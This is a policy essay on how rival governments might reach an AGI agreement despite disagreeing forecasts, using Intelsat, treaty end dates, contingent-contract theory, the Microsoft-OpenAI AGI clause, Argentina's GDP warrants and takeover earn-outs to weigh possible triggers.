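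The founders of Intelsat, the satellite consortium, dealt with the disagreement by making their first agreement temporary. It was signed on 20 August 1964, with Britain, Canada and Japan among the first members, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). The text published by the FCDO (1966), Britain's foreign ministry, shows that members owned the satellites in proportion to what they contributed. Comsat's initial share was 61 percent, and it could not fall below about half under the interim terms. The shares were based largely on forecasts of each country's long-distance telephone traffic. The agreement also required the members to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969.

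By then Intelsat had many more members, and some had begun to build satellites. France and West Germany had agreed in 1967 to develop one together. The United States had circulated its ideas for a permanent agreement that October, in a paper included in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967–1969*. In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, the American negotiator Abbott Washburn recalled that about 69 members wanted an international organisation rather than one that the United States dominated. He thought this was one reason the talks took so long.

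One proposal at the 1969 conference was to replace the forecasts with measurements of use. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) gives the example of a member that had a 3 percent share but accounted for 4 percent of the system's use. It would buy another 1 percent, and its payment would help compensate members whose shares were falling. If the system were worth a hypothetical $300 million, the member would pay $3 million.

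The permanent agreement adopted this principle. Members signed the agreement in August 1971, and it took effect on 12 February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1971). Intelsat would adjust each member's share every year to match its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the governing board. Comsat would continue to manage the system under contract for six years. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the 1980s.

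The members did not have to agree in advance on how fast each country's traffic would grow. A government that expected its traffic to grow quickly could count on a larger share later, and one that doubted the forecast would give up share only if the forecast came true. Traffic was also easy to measure. Because the members were the system's main customers, a country that wanted a bigger share had to use the satellites and help pay for them.

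Intelsat's other members could not force new terms on the United States. The permanent agreement could take effect only if the members that ratified it held at least two thirds of the shares, and Comsat, the US member, held more than a third. Until then, the interim terms would continue. The United States had agreed to renegotiate while keeping a veto over the result, but it rejected a seabed treaty under which other countries could change the rules without its consent.

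Other conditions made Intelsat easier to agree on. Most of the important members were American allies. The other members could refuse to provide ground stations or build rival systems, so the United States gained by keeping them in. It also did not have to fear that a smaller share would threaten its survival. The Soviet Union, which had little international telephone traffic and would have received a tiny share, stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Forethought proposes Intelsat as a model for governing AGI, but Intelsat never had to win over the United States' main rival.

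### How often treaties expire

Temporary terms are common. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2020) studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical agreement had a limited duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones had an end date.

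In an earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) explained the limited duration of agreements as a kind of insurance. States may refuse to sign if they think events could change what they get from an agreement, and an end date lets them renegotiate. Her model predicts more end dates when states are more uncertain or more averse to risk, and fewer when end dates are more burdensome to use. Data from a random sample of agreements strongly supported these predictions.

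During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, some countries without nuclear weapons worried about what they would lose by agreeing never to acquire them, when nobody knew how nuclear technology or their own security would develop. The treaty therefore ran for 25 years at first, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

The sample contains only agreements that states reached, so these findings do not show whether end dates save deals that would otherwise fail. It leaves out any talks that failed even though negotiators offered an end date. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that states' choices about end dates depend heavily on the laws and institutions already in place when they negotiate, as well as on uncertainty.

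Uncertainty in Koremenos's account can also be shared. Two governments that don't know what a technology will be worth may sign a five-year treaty and wait to find out. If each is instead sure of its own conflicting forecast, both may still want a short treaty because each expects to be in a stronger bargaining position when it ends. An end date can therefore persuade them to sign, but it may only postpone their disagreement.

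### Where AGI differs

In the seabed and satellite negotiations, states with different forecasts agreed on how to divide the money by tying it to profits or traffic. The atomic negotiators had nothing comparable to measure, because they were mainly bargaining over security. But three cases are too few to show that this difference explains the outcomes. The atomic talks also had the highest stakes and the deepest distrust, and any of these factors could have been enough to make them fail.

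An AGI deal would combine elements of all three cases. States could divide revenue from AI services by formula, as the seabed negotiators did with mining profits. But AGI might also bring military power, and a state with a generous share of the revenue could still fear the state that controlled the technology. Governments almost completely controlled early nuclear technology, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI and already use it throughout the economy. They also expect AI development to be harder to verify than nuclear tests or missile deployments, which states can observe from outside.

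AGI is also harder to forecast. In 1946 the Americans knew that a bomb was possible and how to make one, and they had only one serious rival to assess. Gordin notes that predicting when the Soviets would have a bomb was much easier than predicting AGI, yet well-informed people's estimates ranged from two years to twenty, and some thought the Soviets would never succeed. Nobody has built AGI, and governments do not share a definition of it.

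Being late to AGI could also hurt a state more than being late to nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after the United States and still became its equal, because a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would similarly stop adding to a state's power. If there is no such point, a state that wrongly expected to have time to catch up might never do so.

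Intelsat's members had seven years to replace their temporary terms, and the seabed negotiators had twelve years to see that the expected mining boom was not coming. A temporary AGI agreement would also give states time to learn and renegotiate if progress were gradual. If AGI quickly led to an intelligence explosion, the leading state might no longer need a deal by the time the agreement came up for renewal.

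## How could a contract that depends on later events satisfy both sides?

Intelsat's payments depended on each country's telephone traffic, and the payments in the seabed negotiations depended on profits from the nodules. The parties therefore did not have to agree on how fast traffic would grow or what the nodules were worth, and each could sign expecting to do well under the formula. Two governments that disagree about AGI could do the same if they found suitable events to tie their shares to.

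### How much to stake on each event

The theory of such contracts grew out of insurance. Karl Borch's *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962) showed how insurers should divide risks among themselves. Robert Wilson's *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) studied groups whose members may also disagree about how likely the risks are.

Suppose a leader and a follower are deciding how to divide their gains in each of several possible events. The leader could give up a little in one event in return for a little more in another. If the two governments would make that swap at different rates, some version of it leaves both better off. They have run out of such swaps when

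(leader's probability × value to it of one more unit) ÷ (follower's probability × value to it of one more unit)

is the same in every event. If the total is fixed and two cautious governments share the same beliefs, each should get the same share whatever happens. If their beliefs differ, each should get more in the events that it thinks likelier than the other does.

Suppose two governments have 100 units to divide and disagree about whether AGI will arrive before a certain year. The leader puts the chance of early AGI at 70 percent, and the follower puts it at 20 percent. Both value resources on a logarithmic scale, and neither has the stronger bargaining position. Under the rule, they then divide the units in each event in the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, which is 70 to 20 if AGI is early and 30 to 80 if it is late.

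| When AGI arrives | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 78 | 22 |
| Late | 27 | 73 |

The leader values this contract as much as a guaranteed 56.8 units, and the follower as much as a guaranteed 57.4, which are 14 and 15 percent more than an even split. The two values add up to more than 100 because each government expects the event that favours it. If each thought racing was worth a guaranteed 55, no fixed split of the 100 units could satisfy both, but both would sign this contract.

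The same method works when one side is stronger. Suppose the leader could insist on two thirds of the gains under a fixed split. The matching contract would give it 87.5 if AGI came early and about 43 if it came late. The leader would value this contract at about 71, compared with 67 under the fixed split, and the follower would value its share at about 42, compared with 33.

The more cautious the governments are, the less their shares should vary. Prescott, Spier and Yoon (2014), in *Trial and Settlement*, derive a formula for this from a model of lawsuits, using a different scale on which a party's caution does not change with its wealth. The best gap between what one side receives in the two events is

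ln(ratio of the two sides' odds) ÷ (sum of the two sides' risk aversion).

In the example, the leader's odds on early AGI are 7 to 3 and the follower's are 1 to 4, so the leader's odds are about 9.3 times as high. Suppose each government would accept a guaranteed 25 units instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing. Each government's share should then differ by about 45 units between early and late AGI. If both were twice as risk-averse, so that they would accept a guaranteed 14 units, the difference should be only about 22.

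The two asset owners in Yıldız's example put off trading because each was almost sure that a coming signal would favour its own asset. If they can bet on the signal, they agree at once to a contract that gives both assets to whichever owner it favours. Each values that contract as much as a guaranteed 20.25, while waiting is worth 16 to one owner and 18 to the other. Yıldız concludes that earlier explanations of delay through optimism had implicitly assumed that the parties could not bet.

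A contract can achieve this while leaving out any event that does not affect the gains and about which the parties agree. However, offers have to expire before the news arrives. In another of Yıldız's examples, one owner's offer would stay open until after the signal. The other owner would wait and accept only if the result was in its favour, so the first has no reason to offer any trade. A government that proposed a bet on the date of AGI and left the offer open for three years would have the same problem.

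### When both expect to win

Disagreement about who would win is harder to bridge. In the earlier example, two states are each 80 percent sure of winning a race that they expect to destroy a fifth of the gains. Each demands at least 64 of the 100 units, so no fixed split satisfies both. Suppose they agree instead that whichever state is ahead on a set date will get 75 units and the other 25. If each is also 80 percent sure of being ahead on that date, each values the contract at 65 units (80 percent of 75 plus 20 percent of 25), which is more than the 64 it demands.

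| Share of the state that is ahead | Share of the other state | Value to each government | Better than racing (64)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | No |
| 70 | 30 | 62 | No |
| 75 | 25 | 65 | Yes |
| 80 | 20 | 68 | Yes |
| 100 | 0 | 80 | Yes |

Any contract that gives more than about 73.3 units to the state that is ahead will satisfy both states. Neither government has to become less confident. Even if both were certain of winning, each would value racing at 80 units and would accept a contract that gave slightly more than 80 to the state that was ahead. Any government that thought it had a chance of winning would prefer a contract that gave that state everything to a race, because the winner would still take all the gains but a fifth of them would not be destroyed.

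But if the contract prevents the race, nobody will learn who would have won. The states have to use some other measure of who is ahead, and each may be less confident of leading on that measure than of winning the race. Suppose each is still 80 percent sure of winning a race but only 70 percent sure of having the better models on the set date. The contract is then worth 60 to each, so both prefer to race. To change that, they would need to promise at least 85 units to the state that was ahead. If each were less than 64 percent sure of being ahead on the date, even a promise of all 100 would not be enough.

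They could keep competing until the set date to find out who was ahead, but this would cause some of the damage they wanted to avoid. The 75–25 contract stops being worthwhile if competing until then destroys more than about 1.5 percent of the gains. An 80–20 contract remains worthwhile up to a loss of about 6 percent, and a 90–10 contract up to about 13.5 percent.

A larger prize also gives the states more reason to compete hard. Prescott and colleagues model two litigants who can each improve their chances by spending more on the case, and find that each side's spending rises with the square of the gap between the high and low awards. If states behaved the same way, a 75–25 contract would lead to a quarter as much spending as a winner-take-all contract.

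Sometimes the states can avoid this problem by betting on the reason for their confidence instead. The two governments in the earlier example agreed on the odds of winning for each AGI date but disagreed about the date. The leader was sure AGI would come early, so it gave itself an 80 percent chance of winning and demanded 64 units. The follower was sure AGI would come late, so it expected even odds and demanded 40. They could agree to split the gains 70–30 in the leader's favor if AGI came early and 50–50 if it came late. The leader would then expect 70 units instead of 64, and the follower would expect 50 instead of 40.

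Whichever state was right about the timing, both would also do better under this contract than by racing. If AGI came early, the leader would get 70 instead of an expected 64 from racing, and the follower would get 30 instead of 16. If it came late, each would get 50 instead of an expected 40. The states can learn when AGI arrives without racing, although a joint project could change the date, and they would still have to agree that it had arrived. The method fails if each government expects to win whatever the date, perhaps because each thinks its own scientists are better.

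### Lawsuits with a floor and a ceiling

Litigants already make bets of this kind in high-low agreements, which put a floor and a ceiling on the payment before the trial. Prescott and colleagues describe the case of Delbert Sanders, who was injured in 2004 when a large truck hit his stationary pickup. He demanded $1.3 million, and the other side offered $500,000. They could not settle, but they agreed that he would receive at least $300,000 and at most $1.5 million. The jury awarded $5.25 million, so Sanders received the maximum of $1.5 million.

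In Prescott and colleagues' model, optimistic parties who find a trial cheap enough go to court without an agreement if the possible awards are close together. If the awards are far apart, a high-low agreement lets them keep part of the bet while protecting them from the most extreme results.

The model rules out contracts that pay the plaintiff more for losing than for winning, since these would reward litigants for sabotaging their own cases. It also rules out contracts that raise the stakes beyond what a court could award. Without that limit, optimistic litigants who did not mind risk would want to make the gap between the two payments as large as possible.

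The researchers tested some of the model's predictions on the records of a large American insurer. High-low terms came up in 935 of about 46,000 disputed claims that closed between 2004 and early 2009, and the parties agreed to them in 246. The average floor was about $44,000 and the average ceiling about $161,000. Of the 246 claims with agreements, 99 went to trial or arbitration, and the parties later settled the other 147 in full.

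High-low talks were more common when the result was hard to predict. Compared with predictable claims that were expensive to litigate, unpredictable claims that were cheap to litigate had five to nine times the odds of involving such talks instead of an ordinary trial or arbitration. Unpredictable claims that were expensive to litigate had four to five times the odds. This pattern fits the model, but Prescott and colleagues could not observe what the litigants believed or how cautious they were, so the agreements could have been mainly insurance, with differences in belief playing only a small part.

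The records also showed no clear sign that high-low agreements reduced legal spending, although the spending model predicts they should. One possible reason is that the insurer employed its own lawyers, so many costs were already fixed. The parties also signed late, on average 32 months into disputes that lasted 39 months. A treaty that capped the winner's gains would similarly do little to slow a race if governments signed it after building their data centres.

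Under a high-low agreement, the trial still happens, so the closest equivalent for AGI is a promise by the eventual winner of a race to leave the loser something. Consider two hypothetical governments that are each 80 percent sure of winning and value resources by their square root. If racing destroys a fifth of the 100 units of gains and leaves the loser with nothing, each government values the race as much as a guaranteed 51 units or so and rejects an even split. A promise that the winner would give the loser about 5 of the remaining 80 units would raise that value to about 54. If they could make a similar bet without racing, each would value it at 68, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the race.

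Companies make limited bets too. When the bank First Union offered to buy BancFlorida in 1994, it promised 0.669 of its own shares for each BancFlorida share as long as its share price stayed between $41.875 and $44.875. BancFlorida's shareholders would instead receive First Union shares worth $28 for each of their own if the price fell below that range, or $30 if it rose above it. Prescott and colleagues suggest that such terms may let buyers and sellers act on different forecasts of the share price while limiting what either can lose.

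One plaintiffs' attorney objected that a high-low agreement "reduces the whole concept of a judicial proceeding to a wager". Most jurisdictions place some restrictions on these agreements, according to the Civil Jury Project's *High Low Agreements*. Politicians might find a wager on AGI even harder to defend, because the losing government would have to explain why it had staked national wealth on a bad forecast.

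### Getting negotiators to bet

Negotiators do not always use contingent terms when they could. *It's a Bet!* (Kray, Lind and Thompson, 2005) argues that they are most likely to find such terms if they treat their differences as a problem to solve together and explore the options thoroughly. The paper reports two experiments that varied the negotiators' relationships and how accountable they would be for the result. In one, participants negotiated a deal whose total value they could increase by bargaining well, and in the other, they responded to a written scenario.

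The results supported the researchers' prediction that negotiators would be less likely to solve problems together or agree on contingent terms when these two concerns were out of balance. A diplomat who feared criticism at home but barely knew the other side's negotiators might be in that position. Regular meetings between the two sides could help, although experiments with volunteers cannot show how much such meetings would help governments.

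A proposed bet can also help a government tell whether its rival is sincere. Suppose a follower demands generous terms because it claims to be 80 percent sure of being ahead on the set date. If it is sincere and cares only about the average amount, it should value the 75–25 contract at 65 and prefer it to an even split. If it privately puts its chance at 30 percent, the contract is worth only 40 to it, so it should prefer the even split. But a cautious government might also choose the even split because it fears losing the bet. On the logarithmic scale, a government would choose the bet only if it was more than about 63 percent sure of being ahead.

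Eliaz and Spiegler (2005) suggest in *Speculative Contracts* that an employer may offer a choice of contingent contracts to find out what an employee believes. A leader could similarly offer a follower either a fixed 25 units or a contract that paid 10 if AGI came early and 40 if it came late. A follower that gave early AGI a 20 percent chance would value the second option at 34 and choose it. One that gave early AGI a 70 percent chance would value it at 19 and take the fixed amount.

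Adding contingent terms may also make later bargaining harder. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013) argue that the parties to a contract may treat its terms for one event as a reference point if something else happens. A treaty that gave the leader 78 percent if AGI arrived by 2032 would leave the two sides less to argue about if it arrived by then. But if a system arrived in 2033 that only one side considered AGI, the leader might still think it was owed 78 percent. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart show that a less detailed contract can be better if the parties agree on what a reasonable division would be, but governments with very different forecasts may not agree on that either.

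States that cannot agree on a joint project might still start with a smaller bet, such as tying one payment or one shipment of chips to a forecast on which they disagree. *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement* (Prescott and Spier, 2016) similarly describes settlement as a continuum of possible agreements instead of a choice between ending a dispute and going to trial.

### Betting is different from insurance

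Forethought's proposed deal between the United States and China is insurance, because the two governments agree on the odds. Under Borch's rule, a fixed division is also preferable in that case, since two cautious governments with the same beliefs have no reason to bet on who will be ahead.

If each of those governments were instead 80 percent sure of being ahead, and the two were equally strong bargainers, the best contract on the logarithmic scale would give 80 percent of the gains to the state that was ahead. Each would value that contract as much as a guaranteed share of about 61 percent. Risk-neutral governments with the same beliefs would do best, by their own estimates, to give all the gains to the state that was ahead. The best contract is therefore closer to an even split when governments are more cautious or less confident of being ahead.

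In another of Forethought's examples, Beth pays Bill if private owners can acquire resources in space by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they cannot. Both can want this contract even if they agree on the odds, because Bill has more use for additional resources when they are already plentiful, while Beth wants to protect herself against having few.

An agreement that attracts both sides only because they disagree can lose one side's support if that side changes its mind before any payment is due. In the first timing example, the follower thought early AGI had a 20 percent chance and valued its contract at 57 units. If new evidence persuaded it that the leader's estimate of 70 percent was right, it would value the contract at only about 32. It would then wish it had accepted an even split, which would still be worth 50 because it does not depend on when AGI arrives.

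### Are the gains real?

Each government gains from the contingent contract by its own estimate. But the two estimates cannot both be right, so some economists would say that part of the gain is an illusion. Philippe Mongin, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), argues that unanimous support for a choice is a weaker reason to make it if people support it because of conflicting beliefs.

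The timing contract shows how large this illusion can be. A neutral observer who put the chance of early AGI at 45 percent, midway between the two governments' estimates, would value the contract at about 44 units for the leader and 43 for the follower on the same logarithmic scale. By that estimate, both governments have given up an even split worth 50 units each for a gamble worth less to both.

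Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler (2014) propose a stricter test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone must prefer the trade given their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one set of beliefs they could all share and still prefer the trade. The timing contract fails this test when compared with an even split, because cautious governments that share any estimate of the date cannot both gain by making their shares less certain.

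The result is different if the alternative is a race. Suppose both states agree that the leader has a 50 percent chance of winning a race and the same chance of being ahead on the set date. The 75–25 contract is then worth 50 to each state, while racing is worth 40. Both states gain from the contract if their shared estimate of the leader's chance is between about 17 and 83 percent. They gain because they avoid destroying 20 units, so neither has to be overconfident for the contract to benefit both.

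An 80–20 contract is even easier to defend. If the state ahead on the set date would also have won the race, it gets 80 units, the same as it would have gotten by racing, and the other state gets 20 instead of nothing. Neither state therefore expects to do worse under the contract, whatever it believes about who would win. The less reliably the contract's measure of who is ahead predicts victory, the weaker this argument becomes, because a state that would have won the race might receive only 20. The argument also depends on racing destroying value. If it destroyed nothing, the winner could get 100 by racing, and the contract would only move 20 units from the winner to the loser.

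The objection to spurious gains from conflicting beliefs applies even more strongly to the race itself. Yildiz points out that in the basic lawsuit model, parties fail to settle only when going to court is efficient by their own beliefs. Racing is efficient in the same sense for two governments that are each 80 percent sure of winning, because each prefers it to an even split. But no shared belief could make both prefer it, since racing leaves only 80 units to divide. Anyone who distrusts gains from conflicting beliefs therefore has a strong reason to prefer the contract to the race, though an even split would avoid both the loss from racing and the bet.

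Contingent terms are therefore most useful when the governments cannot agree on a fixed split, and the bet should be no larger than necessary. In the example, promising slightly more than 73.3 units to the state that is ahead is enough. The governments may want to stake much more, because each would value a winner-take-all contract at 80 units. But that contract would leave the loser with nothing, giving it a strong reason to break the agreement once it saw that it was losing. With the smaller bet, the loser would still receive more than a quarter of the gains.

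## Can the parties agree on whether the condition has been met?

In the timing contract that gave the leader 78 units if AGI came early and 27 if it came late, just over half of the gains depended on when AGI arrived. Each government therefore has a reason to read the evidence in its own favour. To prevent this, the two have to choose the trigger, the observable event on which a payment or duty depends, before either knows which answer will favour it.

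A usable trigger has to pass four tests:

- Both sides can observe it. A result that only the leader's engineers have seen is no use, because the follower has no reason to believe it.
- Neither side can manipulate it cheaply, whether by faking it, rushing it or holding it back.
- It tracks what the two sides disagree about. An event that both consider equally likely gives them nothing to bet on.
- It occurs before the terms become unenforceable, which for AGI means before one state is strong enough to ignore the treaty.

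Few events pass all four. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but the count is weak evidence of whether AGI is near. AI taking over most AI research would be much stronger evidence, but it would probably come too late. Finke finds a similar conflict in treaties that limit AI, where the conditions that best capture the danger are generally harder to verify.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

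Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to use AGI as a trigger in a contract. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019 until the clause disappeared.

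OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition gives no way to tell which work counts or how to compare a system with people. OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposite interests, because OpenAI would gain control of its technology by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would gain by denying that AGI had been reached.

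A later, undisclosed agreement from 2023 reportedly defined AGI in financial terms. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The news site The Information described the agreement in a December 2024 report, which Willison quotes second-hand.

Accountants can check profits more easily than anyone can check whether a system outperforms people. But the reported definition depended on the ability to generate profits, which is partly a forecast. Profits can also be a poor guide to capability. A company might earn $100 billion from many narrow products, while a system that outperformed people at most jobs might earn little if competitors sold something similar. The definition made sense for investors, who mainly wanted to know whether they would get their money, but it would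 suit two governments worried about military power much less well.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft, and customers using OpenAI's API would access its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first (Microsoft, 2025).

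The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI, which the earlier ones had forbidden. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would have to stay within limits on computing power. Those limits were well above what developers used to train models at the time.

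The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI just to escape its payments, but the process began only when OpenAI declared AGI. That was reasonable while OpenAI stood to gain from declaring, but a state that would owe money once AGI arrived could stay silent, so a treaty would have to let either side call the panel. The 2030 date was a useful precaution because it limited how long a dispute over the research rights could matter.

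In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced terms that no longer depended on AGI. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, as do The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026). Willison's history records no declaration of AGI, so the panel apparently never had a case to decide.

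The companies may have dropped the clause for reasons unrelated to its wording. Directions on Microsoft describes a planned deal in which Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI would use Amazon's chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal, and the April terms let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider. Still, two companies that shared a legal system and had strong reasons to keep working together chose fixed dates and a cap over terms that depended on deciding whether AGI had been reached.

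The Decoder expects Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder, to profit mainly through its shares from now on. Those shares are worth more if the technology proves more valuable, and nobody has to declare that AGI has arrived. States could get the same benefit by sharing revenue or equity, at least for financial gains.

### Argentina's growth figures

In 2005 Argentina was restructuring some $94 billion of debt after a default, and some of its institutional creditors thought its growth forecasts were too pessimistic. It therefore offered creditors an additional security that would pay only if the economy grew fast enough. Two governments that disagree about the gains from AGI might make a contingent contract for much the same reason. *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), an English Court of Appeal judgment, sets out the security's terms and how they led to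 a lawsuit.

The contract included a table of gross domestic product (GDP) levels for every year from 2005 to 2034. The table implied growth of 4.26 percent at first, falling to 3 percent from 2015 on. Argentina would pay for any year in which GDP was above the level in the table and had grown faster than the table implied. The holders would share 5 percent of the excess GDP until their total payments reached 48 percent of the securities' face value.

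Argentina measured its own GDP, which can be done honestly in more than one way. Statisticians remove the effect of inflation by valuing output at the prices of a base year, and they are supposed to adopt a newer base year every five to ten years. They also add new products and methods when they do this, which can change growth rates a lot. Argentina's 2008 growth was 6.76 percent with 1993 as the base year and 3.10 percent with 2004. The judges observed that there is no "true" GDP for either figure to match.

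In March 2014 Argentina published its 2013 GDP using the 2004 base for the first time, and reported growth of 2.93 percent. The government adjusted the contract's table once to fit the new base, which left the required growth at 3.22 percent, and announced that it owed nothing. The holders argued that the contract required a new adjustment every year, so that a payment would be due whenever one would have been due under the 1993 base. A former member of the government calculated that under their reading the required growth was about 1.38 percent.

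Four funds with about 48 percent of the securities sued Argentina in London in 2019, according to Reuters' *Argentina loses appeal to overturn $1.7 bln bill in UK securities case* (2024). They won in 2023 and again on appeal, and the courts ordered Argentina to pay all holders about €1.3 billion for 2013. The outcome depended on one short provision, whose wording lawyers for both sides had examined before the sale. Everyone had expected the base year to change.

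The holders also claimed that Argentina had calculated the figure in bad faith, but the courts did not need to decide this. Argentina had an innocent reason for the change, since the International Monetary Fund had been pressing it to replace an outdated method that the Fund thought overstated GDP. But Argentina could choose when to switch, and if it had waited another year, it would have owed a payment for 2013 even on its own reading of the contract. English law forbids a party from making such a choice arbitrarily or for an improper purpose, but the judges noted that a government may still choose the cheapest of several acceptable options. A state can therefore manipulate a trigger by timing a change in method, without publishing a false number.

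The fixed threshold made the choice more valuable. By Argentina's calculation, growth fell 0.29 percentage points short of the threshold, which reduced the payment from more than a billion euros to nothing.

The holders won in court but still haven't received most of their money. MDZ's *Argentina perdió en Reino Unido y podría enfrentar embargos* reports that Britain's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2024, and that Argentina won a parallel case before a judge in New York. La Nación's *La Justicia británica ordena a la Argentina revelar activos* reports that the London claimants collected €313 million that Argentina had deposited as a condition of its appeal, and that the court later ordered Argentina to disclose oil contracts and foreign bank accounts that might help them find assets to seize.

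In March 2026 the claimants' lawyers said in Quinn Emanuel's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026) that about €1.6 billion, including interest, was still unpaid. They also filed a new claim for 2017, 2021 and 2022, which they valued at €1.58 billion and which involves another dispute about data. The court had ordered Argentina to produce figures using a method as close as possible to its old one, and the claimants say the new series puts 2013 GDP 12.5 percent below the court's finding.

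*Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza, 2026) reported in June that a settlement with two other creditors had removed an obstacle to talks. By late September, more than twelve years after the growth in dispute, the holders were still trying to register the London judgment in the United States (El Cronista, *Una jueza de EE.UU. autorizó a un fondo buitre a embargar activos*).

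AI tests also need updating as models master the old ones, so a treaty based on a test score could run into the same problem. Before Argentina sold its securities, economists had suggested two ways to deal with revisions to growth figures. A contract can use the figure published by a certain date and ignore later revisions, or it can require the government to keep calculating the old series until the contract ends. Two states could similarly keep using the same test and scoring rules for as long as the treaty lasted. This would avoid arguments about revisions, but the test would become a worse and worse guide to what AI could do.

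### What happens to earn-outs

Contingent payments are common in company takeovers. In an earn-out, the buyer pays part of the price later, and only if the business meets agreed targets, such as a revenue level or regulatory approval. This lets a sale go ahead when the seller thinks the business is worth more than the buyer does. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) found earn-outs in 24 percent of private takeovers outside the life sciences in 2025, up from 17 percent between 2014 and 2022. Among biotechnology and drug companies, the figure was 78 percent.

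SRS Acquiom represents selling shareholders after takeovers, so it can see what they eventually receive. Its *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report* covers 100 deals outside the life sciences in which an earn-out had come due, with more than $3.6 billion at stake. Buyers paid something in 59 percent of the deals, but only 21 percent of the maximum total. Sellers contested the result in 28 percent of the deals and got more money in 17 percent of those contests, or about five deals. Only 3 percent of the deals went to a final judgment in court or arbitration. In the life sciences, about 22 percent of the milestones that came due were at least partly successful, and sellers received 19 percent of the money.

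An earn-out can pay little and still have worked, because buyers insist on earn-outs when they doubt the seller's forecast, and they are often right. But the buyer also runs the business after the sale and can affect whether it reaches the targets, and these figures cannot show whether low payments reflect the forecast or the buyer's conduct. The figures also leave out contested earn-outs that were still unresolved, so the true dispute rate is probably above 28 percent. Even so, most sellers accepted the result or settled without a judgment, which is encouraging for contingent contracts that a court can enforce.

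One of the largest disputes was over surgical robots. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash and promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's robots reached ten milestones by 2024. It paid none of the $2.35 billion. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) explains how the sellers' lawsuit ended.

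The first milestone for one of the robots required approval through the route that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for devices similar to ones already on the market. The agency then decided that this robot needed the route for novel devices. A lower court treated approval by the second route as equivalent, but in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it in the contract. A treaty that named one AI benchmark could fail in the same way if the benchmark's developers withdrew it, unless the treaty also named a successor or a way to choose one.

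The sellers still won most of their damages. Johnson & Johnson had promised to work as hard on the milestones as it usually did on its own priority devices. Instead it made the robot compete with an in-house project, merged the two and stopped rewarding employees for some of the milestones. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

The judges could compare how the company treated the robot with how it treated another product, but an AGI project would offer no such comparison. If the leader owed the follower less when AGI came late, the leader could save money by slowing the project near the deadline, and outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate delay from a technical problem.

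The Delaware court also upheld a finding of fraud over a milestone worth $100 million. Johnson & Johnson's chief executive had described the milestone as "essentially certain" without mentioning that a patient had recently died in a study of the device involved. The sellers had accepted a conditional payment from a buyer that knew more than they did about the condition. A follower would face the same risk if the leader proposed a trigger after privately testing its unreleased models.

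### Which trigger for AGI?

The table rates five possible triggers against the four tests. The ratings are judgements based on how each measure works and on the cases above, not published scores.

| Trigger | Can both sides observe it? | Is it hard to manipulate? | Does it track the disagreement? | Is it early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | With joint testing | No | Weakly | Yes |
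| Length of tasks AI can complete | With joint testing | Partly | Fairly well | Probably |
| Installed computing power | Mostly | Mostly | Weakly | Yes |
| Revenue or economic growth | Mostly | Partly | Well for money, poorly for power | Often not |
| Verdict of an expert panel | The verdict, but not always the reasons | Depends on who appoints it | Potentially well | Depends on its instructions |

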